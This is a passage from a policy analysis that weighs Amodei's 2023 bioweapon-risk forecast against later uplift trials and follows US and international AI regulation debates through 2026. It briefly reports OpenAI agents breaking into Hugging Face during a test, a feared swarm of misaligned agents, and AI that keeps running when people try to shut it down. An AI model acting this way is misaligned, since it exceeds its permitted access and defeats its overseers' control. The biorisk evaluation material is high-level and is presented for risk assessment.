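They gave one reason to think that a lack of information is not the only obstacle to biological attacks. A database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years contains 36 that used a biological weapon, and those killed an average of 0.25 people each.

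OpenAI published a similar comparison in the same month, also based on written tasks, and found that using GPT-4 with the internet gave at most a mild gain over the internet alone. Neither result conflicts with what Amodei told the Senate, since he had said the models of 2023 gave incomplete and unreliable help. The results show how capable the models were at the start, while his forecast was about how quickly they would improve.

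### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public multiple-choice tests used to judge biological risk. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, they have since passed the experts by a clear margin and come close to full marks on most of these tests.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, two months before the forecast's earliest date. It added software that checks questions and answers in real time and blocks a narrow class of dangerous information. It also added more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed this level of protection. Its policy requires the stricter rules unless it can show that a model is far enough below the danger threshold, which it could no longer do. Jared Kaplan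 of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that "we can't rule it out".

The decision is therefore better evidence of the company's doubts than of the danger itself. The evidence behind it is in the model's system card, where Anthropic described a trial much like RAND's. Groups of eight to ten outside participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

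The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. For Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from earlier the same year, the ratio was about 1.5. This is the best public evidence that the models were improving in the way Amodei had predicted, although the groups were small and the scores had wide margins of error.

Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic's outside specialists, who questioned the model over three days, likewise saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. On another test of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than the previous models had, though Anthropic did not trust the marking much.

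Anthropic judged that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that a gain of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was just below the lower limit. The trial could not have reached the upper limit, because the internet-only group averaged 25%, and even perfect plans from the other group would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative limit, a raw gain of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore raise concern, but it could not have produced a clear finding of danger by Anthropic's own standard.

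### In the laboratory

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If these skills are hard enough to acquire, even excellent instructions from a chatbot will not make a beginner dangerous.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot the company ran in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. The group with Claude did no better than the group without it, but everybody did surprisingly well. This made Anthropic suspect that tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than many people thought, though the pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to settle the question.

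A much larger trial, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, was under way when the first of Amodei's two deadlines passed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) turned off.

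The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Staff gave them safety training and a lesson in using chatbots, but no other help. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The middle three tasks were the most essential, and the main question was how many people would finish all three.

Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

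This trial is the strongest evidence against Amodei's forecast at the two-year mark, but it is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It could rule out a very large benefit from AI much more confidently than a moderate one.

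The other results mostly favoured AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on almost every intermediate step that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

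The participants' chat records help explain why models that do so well in written tests did not help them more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Beginners have trouble noticing such mistakes. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users had less faith in their assistants at the end than in the second week.

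None of this proves that tacit knowledge will keep people safe. Shortly before the trial's results came out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb, which shows that a determined amateur can sometimes get past such a barrier. But he worked in chemistry and without a chatbot, so we can't infer from his case how much AI would add in biology.

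The trial also gives Brent and McKelvey some support. Far more beginners than expected managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Nearly everybody failed at the harder steps, with or without AI.

### What Anthropic said about its 2026 models

The models in the laboratory trial were about a year old when Amodei's second deadline arrived, which is a long time in AI. The public has to rely mainly on what developers say about their own newer models.

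In June 2026 Anthropic published a joint system card for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These judgements are compatible because helping someone make an existing weapon is easier than helping them invent one. Amodei's forecast was about the missing steps in causing harm and did not require anything new, so the second judgement does not count against him. The first is close to what he predicted, but it concerns a different group. He feared that AI would "greatly widen" the range of people who could carry out a large attack. A well-resourced group can hire trained biologists and buy equipment, so it was already closer to being able to attempt one. Helping such a group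 makes an attack more likely to succeed without necessarily letting many more people try.

In May 2025 a specialist who tested Opus 4 for Anthropic thought it unlikely to help experts to a substantially worrying degree with new threats. This and the later judgement don't form a proper trend, because experts and well-resourced groups are not quite the same people and the specialist considered only new weapons. Still, they suggest that Anthropic moved within a year from doubt to something like an assertion.

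Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, came out a day before the three years ended. It rated the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, the strongest model the company then had on general sale. For Anthropic's own releases, the June assessment is therefore the best guide to the situation at the deadline.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three main trials compared AI users with people who had only the internet, but they had little else in common.

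| Trial | Who took part | What they did | Safeguards | Result with AI against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Researchers, usually with some biology on each team | Planned an attack on paper | On | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 outside participants | Planned how to acquire a weapon, on paper | Removed | 63% against 25% of the marks |
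| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Classifiers off | 5.2% against 6.6% finished the main sequence |

The gap between the first two rows has at least two likely causes. The models were almost two years newer, and the testers had removed the safeguards, whereas RAND's teams spent part of their time trying to get past the chatbots' refusals. Nobody ran the old models without safeguards in the same exercise, so we can't separate the two effects.

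The last two trials' figures of 2.5 times and 1.4 times measure different things, though they seem to contradict each other more sharply because the trials used models from the same period. The first figure compares marks for written plans, and a group can earn marks for a plan that would fail. The second compares how often people succeed at a physical task. A model could easily double the quality of someone's written answers and barely change their success in the laboratory, because it can do the writing for them but not the lab work.

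Even two success rates can mislead, because the possible relative gain from AI depends on how many people succeed without it. More than half of the internet group grew cells, so AI could not have made success at that task even twice as likely. At a task that almost nobody can do without AI, a few extra successes would look like an enormous gain.

Hong and colleagues thought that experts might get more out of the same model than novices do. The people in their trial who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. A trial of novices may therefore understate how much the model would help a graduate student, who is also a more plausible attacker.

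The remaining disagreement doesn't divide neatly into companies exaggerating and outsiders correcting them. Anthropic reported that its laboratory pilot found no benefit, and that all the plans in its written trial had serious faults. The laboratory trial was designed independently and marked blind, but two funders, including an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. Anthropic is a member of the Forum and had said in 2025 that it was helping to pay for a large laboratory study through it.

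Access is the bigger problem, because outside researchers need the developer's cooperation to test the strongest models without safeguards. A researcher who doubts Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5 can't repeat the test independently. That was also true of the six-month study behind Amodei's original testimony, although Anthropic now publishes scores and group sizes that it withheld in 2023.

### How the forecast holds up

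If the deadline was July 2025, the forecast was wrong about what AI could do. The models of that summer left critical failures in every written plan and gave beginners wrong answers at one of the main laboratory steps. They had improved a great deal since 2023 but had not filled in all the missing pieces.

As of July 2026, the answer is uncertain. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers makes the forecast look much better than it did a year earlier. But Anthropic's own chief executive had made the forecast, and the company did not say that novices could now do what only specialists could do before. On the public evidence, it seems more likely than not that the forecast was somewhat early about untrained people and roughly right about people who already had money and expertise.

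Amodei deserves some credit for choosing the word "risk". He asked senators to prepare for a danger that might arrive within three years, and waiting for proof would have been a mistake. By 2025 Anthropic could not rule the danger out, and by 2026 it was reporting something close to it. His forecast was useful in this way, though it may have been too confident about the date.

Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because it assumed there would be no safeguards, and Anthropic had built some by 2025, partly because of this danger. If they work, an ordinary customer gets much less help than the testers did, and the threat comes mainly from stolen or open-source models, as Amodei had warned. The laboratory trial covered only models from three companies, so it did not test what a beginner could do with the best open-source models from other developers.

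The most useful missing study is a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. None seems to have appeared by early October 2026. It would need to be much larger than the last trial, because if about 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need several hundred people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate.

Testing people with some training, such as graduate students in biology, would also help. It could show how much a model helps those who can recognise its mistakes, a group the existing trial deliberately excluded.

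Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a single project. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, do the work in full, and combine the tasks over months. No trial can measure how many people would want to do this, and the chance that a more capable model leads to an attack depends on that number as much as on the model.

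## What governments did with each proposal

By December 2026 the United States still did not require licences for powerful AI models, and no federal law made companies test them before release. There were two international scientific panels on AI. Governments had gone furthest with Hassabis's proposal, which required the least of them, though it is hard to show that he had much influence on their decisions.

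### The licence that Congress never passed

The proposal to license AI developers had its best chance in the autumn of 2023. On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee where Altman had testified, announced a framework for an AI law under which an independent body would license developers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the framework's other aims were legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

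The senators went further than Altman, who had wanted to exempt current models, including GPT-4. They wanted licences for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in risky situations such as facial recognition, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). The facial recognition clause was closer to the proposal by IBM's Montgomery to regulate particular uses.

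Altman probably made licensing easier to propose, because the senators could point out that a leading company wanted it. But they had other sources for the idea. Bengio asked for licences in July, and CSET's executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software". Nobody can separate Altman's influence from theirs. The senators ignored him on the question that mattered most to OpenAI, which was whether its existing products needed a licence.

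The framework never became law. AGORA still marked it as not enacted in an entry based on a copy from September 2024.

President Joe Biden chose a weaker measure that gave officials no power to refuse a model. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share their safety test results. The order used a compute threshold, which Altman had called the easiest method, and as far as outsiders could tell, no model then on sale had reached it. OpenAI therefore got the exemption that the senators would have denied it. Donald Trump cancelled the order, which he could do without Congress, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

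After the 2023 executive order was revoked, lawmakers in Utah and the House of Representatives used its threshold of 10^26 training operations in bills they wrote in 2026. No model had crossed that threshold in 2023. It now covers more of the industry's leading models but may miss smaller ones that can do the same things.

### Altman's two changes of position

Altman returned to the Senate for the first time in two years on 8 May 2025, to testify at a hearing about beating China in AI. There he called prior government approval "disastrous". Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* that he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow America's efforts.

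Altman had also become less supportive of much milder measures. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to support the development of standards. The heads of the chip company AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Two years earlier, he had proposed safety standards with specific tests to Kennedy as one of three measures.

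Tech Brew noted that a different party was now in power. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". A kinder explanation is that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap since 2023, so any delay would hurt American companies more. Altman's 2023 plan had relied on an American lead in chips to get other countries to go along, and he might reasonably have dropped it if he had lost confidence in that lead. Whatever his reasons, he didn't cause licensing to fail, because the Blumenthal and Hawley framework had already been stalled for well over a year.

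In June 2026 OpenAI moved to a middle position. A day after Trump signed a new executive order on advanced AI, the company proposed compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company could deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman was urging lawmakers to fund testing at the Commerce Department and reject a government approval requirement. The testing would take place mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening.

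A government that can test models but not block their release could at least warn hospitals or power companies before a dangerous one went on sale. But if the testers found a serious problem and the company released the model anyway, the testers could do little except complain.

OpenAI revised its position again on 9 September 2026, after the public had learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups. Much of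 this resembles OpenAI's position of May 2023, including the capability threshold and the exemption for small developers, but it does not include a licence. Lehane wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he did not specify who could make a company comply.

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day, including some it had lobbied against, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to affect the votes. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them that Wednesday, the day of the endorsement.

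### What Congress was considering instead

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties would grow with the size of the developer.

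One clause comes fairly close to a licence that the government can withdraw. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explained that the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A company that needs a licence must satisfy the government before it acts, but under this clause the government would have to show that a catastrophe was close. A model that helped with some steps in making a pathogen and got others wrong might be refused a licence, but it would hardly meet the test for an emergency order.

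The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the House that summer had reached the floor by mid-September. In November the Democrats won both chambers for the Congress that meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was already rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She wanted the bill to leave stricter state laws in force, and she added disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement.

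Some members of Congress now want stricter limits on AI than Altman ever proposed to them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. They define superintelligence partly by a system's abilities, including the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut it down, which is close to the danger Altman raised when Kennedy asked him for rules. But OpenAI's leaders had opposed a halt like the one the bill would impose.

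### Tests, mostly voluntary

Amodei's proposal did somewhat better. On 21 July 2023, four days before he testified, seven companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised the White House to test their models' security before release, partly with outside experts. He was asking Congress to require testing similar to what Anthropic had just promised.

Governments then created bodies that could run such tests. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States placed its own inside NIST, as Amodei had suggested. NIST already led the government's work on AI risk, so officials would probably have chosen it without his suggestion. The Trump administration later renamed the American institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title. Neither institute can require a company to hand over a model.

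Good standards have also been slow to develop. In August 2026 Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* said there was "no timeline" for a safety standard that would make the Trump administration comfortable with general access to the strongest models, and that a standard published immediately might be irrelevant within weeks. Amodei had told the senators in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy. After three years of work, the institutes had evidently not produced a test that officials were prepared to rely on.

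For a while, Amodei stopped pressing for compulsory tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that Anthropic had settled on transparency as the right approach while the technology's risks were still unclear. Companies would disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could write better rules later. He feared that laws written too early would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. That worry was sensible, but it applied equally in July 2023, when he asked Congress to keep models that failed their tests off the market.

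Under the transparency approach, Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei wrote that Anthropic helped to pass them. This is his best claim to have influenced the law, but it is his own account of his company's role, and the three laws fall well short of what he proposed in 2023. OpenAI has said that it also supported all three.

In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Trump administration had also ordered the Justice Department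 in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, so state legislators who wanted such rules had to contend with the president as well as the companies.

In the June essay Amodei again called for compulsory testing, and went further than he had in 2023. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The power to reverse a release would achieve most of what the power to withdraw a licence would, and Amodei asked for it in the same month that Altman told Congress to reject approvals.

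| | Altman and OpenAI | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A licence that the government can refuse or withdraw | Compulsory tests; models that fail stay off the market |
| 2025 | Prior approval would be "disastrous" | Laws that require transparency |
| June 2026 | Compulsory tests, but no government veto | Compulsory tests, with government power to block or reverse a release |
| Autumn 2026 | Mandatory national rules; shared standards for when to slow or stop | Government power to block training, internal use or release; a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next |

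On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including all three in this comparison, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like the July 2023 promises, the accord is voluntary.

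Amodei can claim some credit for the ideas under discussion when they signed the accord. Two and a half weeks earlier, he had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events supports his claim to influence better here than anywhere else in the three years. Still, the attack on Hugging Face had frightened people more than any essay could, and it gave Altman a strong reason of his own to accept inspection.

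### Two panels and no inspector

Hassabis proposed starting with a scientific panel like the IPCC, and this now exists in two versions. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a report on the state of AI science, chaired by Bengio. This became the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026, about a year after the first. The United Nations General Assembly founded a separate panel in August 2025. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity, and their yearly report, like the IPCC's reports, is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

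Both differ from the IPCC in ways that make them faster and easier to ignore. The safety report has appeared roughly once a year, while an IPCC assessment takes about six years. It can appear this often partly because countries nominate advisers to comment on the text but do not approve it line by line. A government therefore cannot have a finding it dislikes removed, but it has not endorsed the finding either. The UN panel has a broader political base because every member state sits in the General Assembly, but that may become a burden if governments start to argue about who belongs on the panel.

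Hassabis probably had little influence on the British proposal for a global expert panel. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 26 October 2023 that he would propose the panel at Bletchley, and cited the IPCC as his inspiration. Hassabis's interview had gone online only two days earlier, and governments don't usually develop summit proposals that quickly. Suleyman and Schmidt had published their plan the week before, and the idea was at least five years old. At most, Hassabis added the support of a leading laboratory when ministers were about to decide.

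No international body inspects AI companies as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and preparations for one have barely started. In August 2026 IFP, an American policy institute, was still recommending that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and "prepare verification measures". A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

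Embedded evaluators are the nearest substitute for IAEA-style inspection. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't refuse its supervisors. Until a law requires them, AI evaluators can work only at companies that invite them, which leaves out any developer in another country that doesn't. The IAEA at least has agreements with the governments it checks.

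### Pacing the frontier

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This follows the logic of Amodei's 2023 testimony, in which a country could be careful only as long as it was ahead. In the June essay he also argued for keeping such policies flexible because, under a fixed list, rules that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of a company's compliance work while some of the biggest risks were left off.

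Seven months after that change, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked everyone to slow down for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

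The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a company that would lose its place by pausing alone would keep it if all the leading companies slowed down by the same amount.

OpenAI's leaders had suggested much the same thing in May 2023, when they proposed that the leading developers agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improved each year. In 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then", because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had told the senators in 2023 that strict standards might make a "substantial slowdown" necessary, but he was describing a side effect of testing, whereas in 2026 he wanted the extra time itself. His objection does not apply to OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which concerned systems that did not exist yet.

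Within days, Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He later explained that he did not mean stopping. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any large training run that it expects to raise a model's abilities significantly. Altman thought companies should start such work without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. In May 2025 he had cited the same competitive pressure to argue against rules.

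Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support, though Altman was the one who matched Anthropic's commitment. The governments were less willing. Trump refused a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Hassabis had correctly identified this obstacle in February 2025, when he complained that countries were cooperating less. In September 2026 the United States and China did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit anyone's progress.

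On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with principles for an American law. The main new proposal was that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after building a much more capable model before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training, internal use or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to caps on computing power but proposed no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* pointed out.

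The waiting period seems easier to apply than OpenAI's yearly limit because it only requires counting days, while OpenAI left open how to measure a year's improvement. If each generation had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, a company could go through the cycle at most four to six times a year. But the wait doesn't limit how large each step is, and a company could try to stay outside the rule by releasing a series of models that were each only slightly better than the last. An agency would still have to decide what counts as "much more capable", which raises the same measurement problem.

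The rest of the package in Congress probably did not originate with Amodei. He argued that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted that passage with approval. Trahan had announced that change to the FRONTIER Act eleven days before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

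Anthropic has begun applying a shorter version to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 8% on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them as it dropped the pledge to pause.

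## How lawmakers received each man

Altman and Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee ten weeks apart. Blumenthal chaired both hearings, and Hawley was the senior Republican at each. The senators received Altman more warmly, mostly because he agreed with them that the government should regulate AI. Few of them discussed either man's account of a catastrophe.

### A warm welcome for Altman

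Many members of Congress had met Altman before he testified on 16 May. About 60 of them had dined with him the night before and questioned him for more than two hours, according to Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023). Representative Anna Eshoo, who co-chaired the House's AI caucus, called him "so forthcoming" and found nothing menacing about him. Senator Mark Warner hosted him at a dinner with more than a dozen other senators that spring, according to the New York Times article *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, as copied by the tracking site News Sniffer. At the hearing, Senator Cory Booker said their earlier conversations had made Altman's values "so compelling" to him.

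Senators at this hearing "heaped praise on the companies", and often on Altman in particular, KTVZ (2023) reported. By contrast, lawmakers had scolded Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon at earlier hearings, Deccan Herald recalled. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again".

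Some of the goodwill towards Altman was personal. After he listed his three rules, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer them, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and owned no shares in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Booker called him "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain OpenAI's non-profit structure so that more people would know about it. Even Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI for much of the morning, told Blumenthal that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him.

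### Agreeing with the senators

All three witnesses in May asked for regulation but differed about how to do it. Graham asked each of them whether the country needed an agency to license AI tools. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about the idea, and Graham told him, "I think you're on the right track."

IBM's Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators, and Graham cut her off repeatedly. He said he could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Montgomery was not against regulation and had conceded that some AI tools might need a licence, but she faced the hardest questioning of the morning because she opposed the agency that Graham and several of his colleagues favoured. Marcus gave the bleakest warning of the three, telling the senators that democracy was under threat, but he supported an agency and nobody treated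 him as Graham had treated Montgomery.

VentureBeat also attributed the soft questioning to Altman and Montgomery's repeated agreement on the need for regulation. The senators pressed harder when Altman disagreed or had no answer ready. Blackburn, who represents Tennessee's musicians, asked how OpenAI would pay artists whose songs it had used. She reminded Altman of Napster, the file-sharing service that cost musicians a lot of money, and asked him to promise not to train models on their work without consent. He said creators deserved control and should benefit, but he did not make the promise. Ossoff warned him that senators would "look very harshly" on technology that harmed children.

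Hawley said that in his experience companies usually capture the bodies meant to regulate them, so he doubted the agency Altman proposed. He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman seemed to think they already could. Hirono said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology, though she was even less persuaded by IBM's alternative. Blumenthal warned that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies' scientists would "run circles around" them unless the agencies had enough money and expertise.

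Altman's hearing was friendly, but several senators disagreed with him or doubted that his plan would work. Axios (2023) wrote that senators were welcoming him as an entrepreneur who kept the United States competitive, "at least for now".

Evidence that Altman's warnings of catastrophe persuaded any lawmakers is much harder to find. Late in the hearing, Hawley listed the dangers of generative AI as lost jobs, lost privacy, the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections, then asked, "Did I miss anything?" His list omitted the danger that Altman's licensing scheme was meant to address, and neither Altman nor anyone else added it. After listening for more than two hours, Hawley evidently thought the list was complete without it.

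### A smaller audience for Amodei

Thirteen senators spoke at the May hearing and only four at the July hearing, partly because many senators were flying back to Washington that day. Blumenthal himself had landed less than an hour before. AI was also less of a novelty in the Senate by then. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counted the July session as the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year.

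On the Friday before Amodei's hearing, President Biden announced the seven companies' voluntary safety commitments, and Amodei attended in person, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI*. Brockman represented OpenAI, and Kent Walker represented Google's parent company, Alphabet. Blumenthal, the chairman, thanked the president but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported. Congress had no such commitments to judge when Altman testified.

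Blumenthal had clearly read Amodei's testimony. In his opening remarks, he said that the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers about two years away and that these dangers might come sooner, giving Amodei's own reasons about chips and algorithms.

But he first asked the witnesses what most threatened the 2024 election, saying that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. Amodei's first answer was therefore about fake videos and propaganda instead of biology.

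When Blumenthal returned to the graver dangers, he imagined a superhuman AI that might, "on its own", develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poison Washington's water supply, whereas Amodei had warned mainly about people using AI to make a weapon. Blumenthal also suggested that all the witnesses thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years off. In reply, Amodei distinguished between his two forecasts. Bengio thought it could take a few years or a couple of decades.

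Senator Blumenthal was Amodei's most attentive and sympathetic listener, but he still merged a warning about terrorists with one about machines that act by themselves. Although he could reasonably have wanted an agency that dealt with both, his account mostly left out how Amodei had carefully sorted the risks by date and cause.

### The questions Amodei did get

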